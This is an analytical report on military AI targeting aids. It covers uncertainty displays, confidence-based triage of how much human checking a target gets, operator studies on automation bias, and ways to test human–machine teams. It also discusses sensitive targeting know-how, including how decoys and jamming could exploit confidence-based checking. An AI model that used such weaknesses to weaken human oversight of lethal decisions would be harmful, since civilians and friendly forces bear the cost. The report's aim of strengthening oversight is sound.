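*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) tested ways to show uncertainty on a commander's map. It used a version of the Tactical Awareness Kit, software that shows units and targets on a shared map, with data from a simulated battle. One design printed the probabilities for each target's identity in a label that was always visible. The other showed a dot that users had to hover over to see the probabilities. The researchers paused the scenario at decision points to test what users understood, and situational awareness was highest with the label.

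The sample was small, and the study compared only these two designs. Pausing the action to question participants may also favour information that is always on the screen. Even so, an officer in a hurry probably won't hover over 300 dots to check for warnings.

Uncertainty about a target's position had clearer effects in an experiment at the Army's C5ISR Center. In *Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Visual Search Cues*, Graybeal, Gerrity and colleagues (2024) asked soldiers to find the one person carrying a rifle in a simulated thermal scene. The people in the scene stood 0.5 to 20 metres apart in an arc at one of three ranges. A symbol above the arc pointed exactly at the target, missed by 1, 3 or 5 degrees, or was absent. The researchers analysed data from 29 soldiers, who each completed 150 scenes with 60 seconds per scene. The table gives the results at the longest range.

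| Cue | Average time saved, compared with no cue | Targets correctly designated |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 21.2 s | 99.3% |
| 1 degree off | 18.1 s | 98.6% |
| 3 degrees off | 13.4 s | 94.9% |
| 5 degrees off | 12.9 s | 94.5% |
| None | – | 70.6% |

A cue that misses the target can still be much better than none. In the most crowded distant scenes, soldiers without a cue found only 39% of the targets. At close range, the size of the cue's error hardly mattered, and every imperfect cue saved about four seconds.

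The camera's field of view may explain why cue errors of 3 and 5 degrees reduced performance by about the same amount. At the longest range, soldiers had to zoom in to see the rifle, and the zoomed view was 2.7 degrees wide. If a soldier centred that view on a cue 1 degree off, the target was still in the picture, but at 3 or 5 degrees the target was outside it and the soldier had to search. A ring marking the likely error would show the operator how far to search before giving up on the cue, although the study didn't test one.

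Every cue in the experiment marked a real target, and each scene had only one target. A soldier who found nobody armed under the symbol could therefore safely keep looking nearby. With real aided recognition, the symbol might be a false alarm, and then a wider search wastes time or leads the soldier to the wrong person. The results show how much error in position soldiers can tolerate when the detection itself is certain.

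### Saying why the system is unsure

The message "Radar jammed, camera only" suggests that the operator ask for a sensor that the jamming doesn't affect, while "62%" gives no hint about what to do next.

| Cause of doubt | Useful next step |
|---|---|
| No radar data, camera only | Request another kind of sensor |
| Vehicle half hidden by trees | Wait, or look from another angle |
| Vehicle unlike the training images | Ask an analyst who knows the type |
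| Two sources disagree | Open both and compare them |
| Position uncertain by 80 metres | Measure again before choosing a weapon |

All five cases could produce the same 62%. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a review from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, concludes that people benefit most when a system explains why it is uncertain. It cites Tomsett and colleagues for this, but their camouflage scenario was an untested illustration. The review also describes an experiment by Schaekermann and colleagues in which experts classified medical data with an assistant. The assistant highlighted cases on which experts were likely to disagree and gave arguments for each possible label. The experts then reviewed a larger share of the contentious cases, but how accurately they corrected the assistant's labels depended on how relevant its arguments were.

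A stated cause can also be wrong. A display might say "radar jammed" when a broken cable has cut off the data, and an operator who believes it may look for a jammer instead of having the drone repaired. It's safer to display what the system has measured, such as "no radar data since 13:50", and to add "possible jamming" only if a receiver has detected a rise in radio power.

The review opens with the American warship USS *Vincennes* shooting down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Officers had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship as if to attack, but its transponder indicated a commercial flight. A display that combined these reports into "hostile, 60%" would have hidden the conflict between them. If the display showed both, an operator could see the conflict and check the altitude again.

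### Clutter and time pressure

This text takes up room. If each of 300 symbols carried three lines of text, the map would have 900 lines over the terrain. The older US symbol standard allows 20 characters for additional information beside a symbol. "Radar jammed, camera only" is too long at 25 characters, but it can be shortened to "NO RADAR, CAM ONLY", which fits.

Time is just as short. Soldiers in the 2024 experiment took 3.3 seconds, which is enough to read about 13 words at a typical 240 words a minute, if they look at nothing else. In the 2022 version they took 15.7 seconds on average. The researchers sped them up in 2024 by showing points on the screen and occasionally ending a trial early. Errors on unblended patterns were about 7% in 2022 and 27% in 2024. Other details of the task changed too, but hurry probably explains some of the difference.

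One sensible compromise is to match the amount of detail to the decision. A soldier on foot might see a box and a short warning, while the analyst who confirms the target sees the causes, sources and test results. The label experiment suggests that anything that could change the decision should always be visible on the map. Designers can hide other details, such as test results, until someone selects a target, but they shouldn't save space by hiding warnings on doubtful targets.

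### Doubt in a language model's text

A language model adds a further difficulty because it can generate both the assessment and the words that qualify it. A figure of "70%" in its answer might come from a separate calculation, such as how often the model reaches the same conclusion over repeated runs, or it might simply be generated text. The two look identical in a paragraph, so the interface should label which it is.

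Wording also matters, although no format is clearly best. Dreslin and Baweja report that Dhami, Witt and De Werd compared probability words with pictures in intelligence analysis. Analysts were slightly more sensitive to differences between the words than to differences between the pictures, but interpreted every format inconsistently. The review also cites Juanchich and colleagues, who found that people respond differently to "I am certain" and "It is uncertain" depending on how expert the speaker is. Software has no such expertise, so it seems better to use an impersonal sentence that names the evidence, such as "One intercept supports this; two drone passes found nothing."

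The review also describes uncertainty about what the user wanted, which a confidence score for the answer doesn't cover. For example, an analyst might ask for "armour near the river", and the model might search only for tanks. Its answer may be correct for tanks and still leave out a column of armoured personnel carriers. If the answer begins with "Searched for tanks within 2 km of the river", the analyst can spot the misunderstanding immediately.

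In a survey of 566 ChatGPT users by Chang and colleagues, follow-up questions reduced users' uncertainty more than passive observation did. But a user can feel more certain without being any closer to the truth. When an analyst asks a model whether it is sure, the reply comes from the same model and is often based on the same evidence. Each statement should therefore link to the report behind it, so that the analyst can check the statement against its source.

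All of this comes from other people's research, mostly outside the military. Dreslin and Baweja planned to interview analysts at four national laboratories about how they read a model's uncertainty, but had not begun the interviews when they published.

### Letting the score decide who checks

A designer can also use the confidence score to decide whether an operator looks at a target at all, so the operator doesn't always see the score. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence* (a paper hosted by West Point), Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff propose this for large wars in which software might find thousands of targets faster than analysts can inspect them.

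For each target, their controller takes the AI's confidence and the commander's risk tolerance, which is set with a knob, both as numbers between 0 and 100. It then chooses one of three levels of checking, and a human makes the final decision at every level. At the maximum, a person verifies every stage. At the minimum, software finds the target, picks a weapon and estimates the danger to civilians and friendly troops, and a person only validates the result and authorises the strike. The moderate level works like the minimum, but a person steps in if the classifier's confidence or the risk assessment fails a strict threshold.

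The controller uses fuzzy logic, which avoids sharp cut-offs by letting a number belong partly to two categories. In the paper's example, a risk tolerance of 33 counts as half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 as half moderate and half high. That activates four rules, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Every rule asks for minimum checking (0), moderate (0.5) or maximum (1). Suppose that two of the four ask for moderate, one for minimum and one for maximum:

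checking score = 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 1) = 0.5

A score below 0.25 means minimum checking and one above 0.75 means maximum, so this target gets the moderate level.

The arithmetic does not reveal whether a confidence score is false. Suppose a unit is using the earlier detector, which gave 1,000 objects the same 87% confidence score in clear weather and in fog. The unit is about to be overrun, so the commander sets a high risk tolerance. If the controller counts 87% as high, it sends all 1,000 detections through with minimum checking, and the officer at the end receives 130 wrong targets on a clear day or 400 in fog. If that officer catches half of them, 200 wrong targets get through in fog. If an analyst had checked the detections earlier and independently caught half of the wrong ones, 100 would have gotten through.

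The moderate level gives little extra protection here because its threshold uses the same score. Decoys would be even more effective, since a convincing one gets a high score and therefore less scrutiny.

Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge the risk of distribution shift and want commanders to know how the system performs in similar conditions. But the controller as described uses the classifier's score, which may not reflect those conditions. One fix would be to replace the score with accuracy measured in comparable weather. In their example, the detector's 60% accuracy in fog would count as closer to moderate than high. The design also accepts extra inputs, so a warning about jamming or unfamiliar images could raise the level of checking regardless of the score. However, an enemy could then overload the analysts by jamming.

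Random checks would be a useful second fix. The paper already recommends that analysts spot-check sensor data for targets the software missed. If they also inspected 50 random detections from the high-confidence group, they would expect to find 6 or 7 errors in clear weather and 20 in fog. The unit would learn that something had changed without inspecting all 1,000 detections.

The paper argues that commanders would find the risk knob more intuitive than a confidence threshold, which is probably true. But a commander can't tell from a setting of 66 how many wrong targets to expect, and that number changes with the weather. A display beside the knob could show the expected errors per 100 targets at the current setting.

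The controller was untested when the paper appeared. The paper suggests experiments and a later version that would learn how much checking to require from how often people correct it. That version would need the random checks even more, because people correct less when they check less, and the software could treat the missing corrections as proof that it was right.

### One report, written twice

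In this invented example, a drone has seen a vehicle through fog. A poor report reads:

> Enemy tank north of the bridge. Confidence 87%. Confirmed by two sources. Recommend artillery.

The same evidence supports a very different report:

> A tracked vehicle, possibly a tank, is 300 m north of the bridge, with a 90% chance that its true position is within 40 m of that point. It is likely a tank (about 60%), as 600 of 1,000 similar detections in fog tests were right. It is not known whose vehicle it is, and the software does not assess this. The detection comes from one thermal camera image taken in fog at 14:02, and the brigade report uses the same image. There has been no radar data since 13:50, and the cause is unknown. A decoy has not been ruled out, and the presence of civilians nearby has not been assessed. A second drone with radar can arrive in 6 minutes for the next check.

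The first version applies a clear-weather score to a foggy image, extends that score to claims that were never tested with the camera, and counts one image twice. The second version is several times longer, but each added line either removes a false impression or gives the officer something to check. The second version doesn't recommend a weapon, because nobody has established whose vehicle it is.

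A soldier near the bridge has no time to read seven entries. The soldier's screen could shorten the report to "TANK? 60% CAM ONLY". This takes 18 characters and still shows that the object hasn't been checked with a second kind of sensor.

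## Can operators tell when an output is unreliable?

A soldier who reads "TANK? 60% CAM ONLY" knows that about four in ten such outputs are wrong, but still has to decide whether this is one of them. Many experiments on military AI measure how often people follow a machine's advice, which is easier to measure than how well they make that decision. The two can differ, because a person who follows most of the advice may still catch the mistakes, and one who rejects half of it may catch no more than they would by chance.

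### Hits, false alarms and bias

Signal detection theory separates these two abilities. Here the "signal" is a wrong output, which the operator flags by rejecting it or sending it for another check.

| | Operator flags it | Operator accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| Output is right | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

These false alarms are the operator's, whereas in earlier sections they were the detector's.

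If 10 of 100 outputs are wrong, an operator who flags 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones raises 26 flags, 8 correct and 18 mistaken, and misses two wrong outputs. Most of the flags are mistaken even though the operator is fairly good at the task, just as most of a good detector's alerts can be false when real targets are rare.

Two measures summarise this performance:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

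response bias = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. Sensitivity measures how well the operator tells wrong outputs from right ones, and zero means no better than chance. Response bias measures how readily the operator flags outputs, right or wrong, and a positive value means the operator is reluctant to flag them.

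| Operator | Wrong outputs flagged, of 10 | Right outputs flagged, of 90 | Sensitivity | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 8 | 18 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Trusting | 5 | about 4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Suspicious | 9.5 | about 44 | 1.7 | −0.8 |
| Guessing | 2 | 18 | 0 | 0.8 |

The first three operators are equally good at spotting mistakes and differ only in how much doubt they need before they act on it. Which one a commander should prefer depends on how much worse a miss is than a needless check. The trusting operator does best if a miss is no worse, and the balanced operator does best if it is ten times worse.

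In this scheme, automation bias and algorithm aversion are mostly the two ends of response bias. A warning such as "the AI may be wrong" can make a trusting operator suspicious without making them any better at finding mistakes. The guessing operator has the same response bias as the trusting one, so researchers who measured only bias couldn't tell them apart.

People seem to change their bias more easily than their sensitivity. In *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, Bryant and Smith (2009) had people play an infantry soldier in a simulation and shoot only at enemies. When the researchers made some of the features that distinguished friend from enemy unreliable, players stayed about equally good at telling the two apart but changed how readily they fired. They became much more reluctant to shoot when friendly soldiers had the uncertain features, and slightly more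 willing when enemies had them.

### Twelve soldiers, dark goggles and a flawed aid

The most informative experiment on this question used no AI. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry*, Kogler (2003) had 12 US military police fire live ammunition at pop-up targets 75 to 200 metres away. In each round, ten enemy targets in tiger-stripe camouflage and five friendly targets in the standard Army pattern appeared one at a time, for three to four seconds or until hit. The soldiers had orders to shoot enemies on sight and to avoid shooting friends.

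The soldiers wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light, with 2% approaching dusk. In some rounds they also had a simulated aid for identifying friendly soldiers. They pressed a switch on the rifle and heard either "friend" or "unknown" through a headset. The 100% reliable version recognised all five friends. The 60% reliable version recognised three and answered "unknown" for the other two, as a real aid would if a friendly soldier's transponder were broken. Both versions answered "unknown" for every enemy. Before each round, the soldiers learned whether they had an aid and how reliable it was.

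The table shows the combined results for all 12 soldiers, who together faced 60 friendly targets in each condition. The last column shows the soldiers' estimates, given after each round, of how much they had relied on the flawed aid rather than their eyes.

| Light let through | Friends shot at, no aid | Friends shot at, 60% aid | Friends shot at, perfect aid | Stated reliance on the 60% aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
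| 75% | 20 | 9 | 0 | 40% |
| 10% | 22 | 12 | 0 | 58% |
| 2% | 41 | 17 | 0 | 77% |

Soldiers wearing the darkest goggles without an aid shot at an average of 3.4 of the 5 friends. The flawed aid cut that to 1.4. The aids didn't make the soldiers noticeably slower or cause them to miss more enemies. Across all conditions, the soldiers failed to shoot at an average of about one enemy in ten.

The soldiers relied more on the aid as their vision got worse, even though they knew it was only 60% reliable. Kogler connects this with misuse of automation, because the soldiers shot at more friends when they relied on an aid that had failed to recognise some of them. But relying on it was still sensible. A soldier who ignored his eyes and shot at every "unknown" would have fired at 24 of the 60 friends, far fewer than the 41 the soldiers shot at when they used only their eyes in the darkest goggles.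 In the clearest goggles, always following the aid would have been slightly worse than using their eyes alone, which led them to shoot at 20.

The label "60% reliable" also describes the aid badly, because 60% is only the share of friends it recognised. In every round, "friend" was right three times out of three and "unknown" meant an enemy ten times out of twelve, so a soldier could trust the first answer completely and the second about 83% of the time. As with the tank detector's 87%, the reader can't tell which claim the number covers.

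### How many of the aid's mistakes did the soldiers catch?

Kogler didn't analyse whether soldiers noticed the aid's individual mistakes, but we can estimate this from the published counts. The flawed aid misleadingly responded "unknown" to 24 of the 60 friends in each condition. If we assume that soldiers never shot at a target after hearing "friend", every friend they hit was one of these 24. We can then count holding fire on the rest of the 24 as catching a mistake, and holding fire on an enemy as wrongly doubting the aid.

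| Light let through | Misleading "unknowns" caught, of 24 | Correct "unknowns" doubted, of 120 | Sensitivity to the aid's mistakes | Sensitivity to friend or enemy, no aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 15 | 16 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 12 | 14 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2% | 7 | 14 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The soldiers caught 63% of the aid's mistakes in the clearest goggles and 29% in the darkest. At each light level, they caught mistakes about as well as they told friend from enemy without any help. That makes sense, since the headset gave them no clue about which "unknown" was wrong and they could only look at the target.

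These are rough figures from 12 people. Some soldiers may have held fire because the target dropped before they could shoot, which would inflate both columns of counts. The assumption about "friend" is also untested for the flawed aid, although soldiers with the perfect aid shot at none of the 180 friends.

Fog would make the task harder than the experiment did. The goggles darkened the soldiers' vision but didn't affect the aid, which made the same number of mistakes in every condition. With a camera-based detector, fog degrades the image for both the software and the analyst who checks its work. Suppose a detector makes 10 mistakes in 100 outputs on a clear day and 20 in fog, and that analysts catch 63% and 29% of them respectively, as these soldiers did. About 4 mistakes would get past the analysts on the clear day and about 14 in fog, almost four times as many, although the detector made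 only twice as many.

### Telling people how reliable the system is

Operators who can't see a system's mistakes for themselves can be told how often it is wrong, but Kogler's soldiers seem to have made little use of this information. On average, they reported relying on the flawed aid only about 10 percentage points less than on the perfect one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Kogler describes a similar result from an earlier laboratory study by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which college students searched pictures of military terrain for camouflaged soldiers with an aid that was 60%, 75% or 100% reliable. The students over-relied on the aid more often than they under-relied on it, and its reliability made little difference to them.

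In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) directly tested the effect of telling people how reliable an aid is. Twenty-four people shot at simulated targets with and without an aid much like Kogler's. The aid's reliability varied, and half of the participants were told how reliable it was. The researchers measured reliance by how far the aid's answers shifted each person's response bias. Among those who were told, the shifts were closer to the amount that the aid's reliability justified.

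In the same experiment, trust in the aid was correlated with both believing it was reliable and relying on it, but believing it was reliable did not predict reliance. An operator may therefore be able to state the correct reliability figure and still not act on it.

Both studies disclosed an average. An average can help an operator choose a sensible response bias, but it can't improve sensitivity, because it is the same for every output.

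In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 instructor pilots in a flight simulator an aid that detected ice on the aircraft and advised how to respond. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail need different responses, so wrong advice can make things worse. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its confidence updated continually during the flight. Over 28 approaches each, the pilots with updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better.

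This is the best evidence that confidence information helps people handle a system's individual mistakes. The study measured a real outcome, stalls, and used experienced pilots. But the pilots could also feel how the aircraft responded and adjust their actions, whereas artillery operators can't recall a shell once they have fired it.

Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) brought the same idea back to rifle combat in *Beyond Identity*. Their displays showed a target's identity and the aid's current reliability at the same time. People set a more appropriate response bias when one symbol combined the two than when the display kept them separate. Display format, covered in the previous section, can therefore affect how people use a disclosed reliability figure.

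Updated confidence helps only if it falls when the system is wrong. Of the two equally accurate invented detectors described at the beginning, one marked some detections at 99% and others at 69%. An operator who can't see the targets at all can still flag every detection marked 69%, which gives a sensitivity of about 2.2, higher than Kogler's soldiers reached as a group with the flawed aid. The other detector marked everything at 87%, so the same operator's sensitivity with it is zero. Sensitivity is also zero against a convincing decoy, however often the display updates.

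### Do soldiers trust AI too much or too little?

Four recent sets of experiments seem to contradict one another. In the largest, Israeli personnel distrusted a targeting system. American students and online volunteers were persuaded by a robot both to carry out simulated killings and to refrain from them. Cadets at West Point seldom followed wrong advice, and Australian cadets seem to have ignored the software altogether.

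*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a rebuilt version of a real targeting system's interface, according to the abstract reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap was largest when many civilians were at risk, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He adds that the experiments found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

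The published summaries report how often people approved strikes, but not how often they caught a bad recommendation. The comparison shows that these personnel trusted software less than they trusted people, but not that they trusted it too little, since they may trust human officers too much. The summaries also don't show whether the extra detail helped participants recognise sound recommendations or made them approve unsound ones as readily as they would have approved an officer's. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project as an experimental survey, so nobody's approval led to a strike.

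Holbrook and colleagues (2024) found nearly the opposite in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark, identified it as enemy or civilian, and decided whether to kill. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

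This design does show harm from following wrong advice. Because the robot answered at random, its disagreement carried no information, and participants would have done best to ignore it. Someone whose first answers are right 70% of the time and who reverses two-thirds of them after a disagreement would be right in only 43% of those cases. However, the participants had little else to go on. They had seen each image only briefly, among several others, and the robot gave no sign to help them tell its good advice from its bad.

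### The West Point cadets

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) comes closer to measuring whether people catch mistakes. In the study, 236 West Point cadets classified aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of the wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds for each image. An AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could change their answers. The study compares the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, who did the same task in 2022.

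The study's main result uses only the easier images, where participants could check the AI's advice against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the advice was wrong, the study's model estimates that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The cadets therefore resisted wrong advice well, but under conditions that favoured them.

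The researchers suggest military education as a possible reason, but the two groups also differed in skill. In untimed practice rounds, the cadets classified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than chance, which gave the public good reason to take advice. A difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill is a less likely explanation, though the adjustment does not rule it out. Another possible explanation is that the groups answered three years apart.

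Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion, defined as rejecting correct advice, in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's. These figures are probably much too high. The researchers describe an analysis of cases in which the AI contradicted the participant, but they seem to have included nearly every trial with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The 236 cadets each saw five easy images, 44% of them with AI advice, which makes about 519 trials, and the analysis included 516. Cadets who were already right and received matching advice had no reason to switch answers, yet would count as averse for not switching. If cadets did as well on these images as in practice, about 200 of the 229 supposed rejections were of this kind.

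Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described an adviser as extensively tested as when it described one as still being tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of justified confidence, and with real systems it might be. In the experiment, though, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The cadets were responding to a claim about reliability that they couldn't check, and a unit in fog might respond the same way to an accuracy figure from clear weather.

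### Labels that made no difference

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues gave 81 Australian officer cadets the role of a gunner controlling a remote weapon. Each cadet watched 12 clips, about 20 seconds long, showing a stranger approaching or passing friendly troops, and decided whether to shoot. The stranger carried either a gun or something harmless, such as a camera or phone. Some clips had labels like those object-recognition software produces, and these labels could be right or wrong. The other clips had no labels.

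The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether cadets made the correct decision. The researchers suggest that the cadets relied on what they saw themselves, or discounted the labels because the briefing had warned that the labels could be wrong.

This is not evidence of good judgement about the software, because a person who ignores every label rejects the right ones along with the wrong ones, which amounts to a sensitivity of zero. If the published coefficients come from an ordinary logistic model, they imply that in the sharper video cadets decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when he had a camera. Most of them shot someone holding a camera. That left plenty of room for a correct label to improve their decisions, although with 81 participants the study could have missed a moderate effect.

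### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study measured.

| Study | Participants | Included wrong outputs? | What the results show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kogler | 12 soldiers | Yes | Friends shot at; catching mistakes only by inference |
| Wang and colleagues | 24 people | Yes | Shifts in response bias |
| McGuirl and Sarter | 30 pilots | Yes | Stalls, and corrections after wrong advice |
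| Holbrook and colleagues | Students and online volunteers | Yes, at random | Reversals, and the resulting loss of accuracy |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | Yes, at random | Following wrong advice |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 cadets | Yes | Effect of right and wrong labels on shooting |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 personnel | Not reported in the summaries | Willingness to approve strikes |

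None of these studies reports asking people to mark outputs they thought were wrong and then scoring both hits and false alarms.

The rest of the disagreement may come from how much people could see for themselves. Holbrook's participants had a fading memory of a picture and followed the robot, while the Australian cadets had 20 seconds of video and ignored the labels. The civilians who could barely classify aircraft followed wrong advice more than the cadets who could classify them. Kogler's soldiers moved from one pattern to the other within a single day, as their goggles got darker. The same person may therefore show algorithm aversion when they can see well and automation bias when they can't. This explanation fits the results reasonably well, but nobody designed the studies to be compared in this way, and their participants, tasks and stakes all differed.

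Unreliable outputs may be most dangerous when operators can't see the situation for themselves, because they then rely on the system and have no independent way to notice its mistakes. Training operators to be more suspicious would make them flag more correct outputs as well as more incorrect ones. A second sensor would give them something to compare the output against.

The experiments also differ from military service in how often the system failed. In the West Point study, the advice was wrong about half the time, which keeps people alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varies. An analyst whose software has been right for 500 images in a row may be less likely to catch the next mistake than a cadet whose system has just failed twice.

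### The Patriot shootdowns

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing all three people aboard. The Patriot's software classified radar tracks using rules rather than a trained network, but its operators also had to decide whether to believe a classification.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars and would therefore threaten the battery itself. The aircraft gave no valid reply to the battery's electronic identification request. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British inquiry found that their training had focused on recognising generic threats and too little on identifying false alarms. On 2 April, another false missile classification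 led to the shootdown of a US Navy F/A-18 and the death of its pilot.

The missing reply from the Tornado resembles the "unknown" in Kogler's headsets because it could mean either an enemy or a friend whose equipment wasn't working. The crew, however, couldn't see the aircraft and had only a symbol and data from the same radar that had produced the false classification.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed the Patriot's performance and found that its operating procedures were largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. That makes sense against a heavy missile attack, when hesitation can be fatal, but Iraq fired few missiles while coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties. The board noted that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to cause a shootdown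 eventually.

These two cases show that trained crews can accept a false classification with fatal results. It isn't possible to tell from them how often this happens, because a false track that an operator correctly rejects causes no accident, and there is no public count of such rejections.

People have also died because operators made the opposite error and rejected a correct output. Kahn and colleagues count the USS *Vincennes*'s shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 as a case of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

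### "Accept. Accept. Accept."

In the same 2024 Bloomberg story by Manson that gave Maven's accuracy figures, a targeting officer in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps described agreeing with the software's conclusions as "Accept. Accept. Accept." He told Manson that he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That leaves 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes.

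This may be automation bias, but a careful operator with a good system would also accept most of what it offered. If 95% of the targets that reach him are correct, accepting three in a row is right 86% of the time. If only 60% are correct, it is right 22% of the time. Whether the story is alarming or reassuring depends on that percentage, which it doesn't give, and on what other people had checked before the targets reached his screen.

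Similar uncertainty surrounds Lavender, the Israeli system that generated lists of suspected militants in Gaza. Early press reports said operators spent only seconds on each name. Kahn and colleagues think that account is probably incorrect. Citing later reporting, they attribute Israel's use of Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders chose to accept. If so, commanders decided how much error to tolerate before any operator saw a name. An operator with excellent sensitivity could still pass wrong targets if orders required no further check of outputs above a certain score.

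## What can tests under bad conditions show?

A commander who accepts every output above a certain confidence score without further checks needs to know how often outputs above that score are correct in the current weather. In a test report, "works in fog" could mean that the model's confidence stays calibrated in fog, that the system displays the model's uncertainty to the operator, or that the operator acts on it. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others.

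### Three claims, three tests

| Claim | Test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence stays calibrated | Run the model on labelled foggy images and compare its scores with the right answers | Whether the scores reach the screen |
| The system passes the warning on | Create a known fault and check every screen and report further along the chain | Whether anyone acts on the warning |
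| The operator acts on the warning | Give people right and wrong outputs and record their decisions | Whether they would do the same in other conditions |

A calibration test needs no operators, but it can need many images. With 1,000 detections in fog that all have the same confidence score, testers can measure an accuracy of 60% to within about 3 percentage points. If the scores are spread over ten levels, testers need roughly 1,000 detections at each level for the same precision.

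A tester might check whether the system passes a warning on by unplugging the radar at 13:50 and looking for "no radar data since 13:50" on the soldier's screen, the brigade's map and the evening summary. She should also check that the warning disappears once the radar works again, because operators will learn to ignore one that never goes away. A system with a well-calibrated model can still fail this test if one program in the chain has nowhere to store the warning.

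Losses at each stage compound. Suppose that in fog the model lowers its score on 80% of its wrong outputs, the display shows 90% of those lowered scores, and operators reject 60% of the wrong outputs shown with a lowered score. The warning then leads operators to reject only 43% of the wrong outputs. They may catch others by looking at the image themselves, so a high catch rate doesn't prove that the warning worked unless testers compare it with the rate among operators who had no warning.

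The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) also covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems. Testers may examine the model alone, but they must evaluate it together with the other components, the human-machine team and the system as a whole. The manual also lists the user's ability to "recognize and react to unexpected DoD system behaviors" among the things to evaluate.

Tools for testing models seem to have developed faster than methods for testing people. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Department of the Air Force, reports that one developer working on Project Maven cut the time to evaluate a model from months to hours. But the tools the study's committee saw checked the accuracy of models in isolation, mostly in computer vision. The study's summary, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial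 Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), found that the department had no standard, repeatable process for setting and assessing measures of how well people and systems work together.

### Designing an operator test

Suppose testers want to know whether a confidence display helps analysts catch the mistakes a detector makes in fog. Each analyst sees one detection at a time and either accepts it or sends it back for another check. The testers know which detections are right.

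The first step is to choose detections so that both kinds of weather include right and wrong ones:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90 | 10 |
| Fog | 80 | 20 |

The testers should score foggy and clear conditions separately. With the mix in the table, an analyst who sends back everything foggy catches 20 of the 30 wrong detections but also sends back 80 of the 170 right ones. If the testers pool the results, he has a sensitivity of about 0.5, which looks better than guessing, although he can't tell a right detection from a wrong one in either kind of weather. If every wrong detection came from fog and every right one from clear weather, he would get a perfect score.

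Each detection in the test set should keep the score the real system gave it. If testers invent the scores and give every wrong detection a low one, the display will look far more useful than it is. The set should therefore include wrong detections with high scores, in the same proportion as in actual use. It should also include a few scenes in which the detector missed a vehicle.

Next, the testers have to keep the system's mistakes about as rare as they are in real use, since frequent mistakes keep people alert, and this makes the test longer. At 80 detections an hour, the rate that the Maven targeting officer gave, judging the 200 detections in the table takes two and a half hours. If the real system were wrong only 1% of the time, an analyst would need 2,000 detections and 25 hours to see 20 mistakes. Raising the error rate to 50% would cut that to half an hour, but the test would then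 measure how well analysts catch errors when they expect one at any moment. Where the realistic rate takes too long, a small group could work at that rate while the main group sees more mistakes, to give some idea of how much the higher error rate inflates the results.

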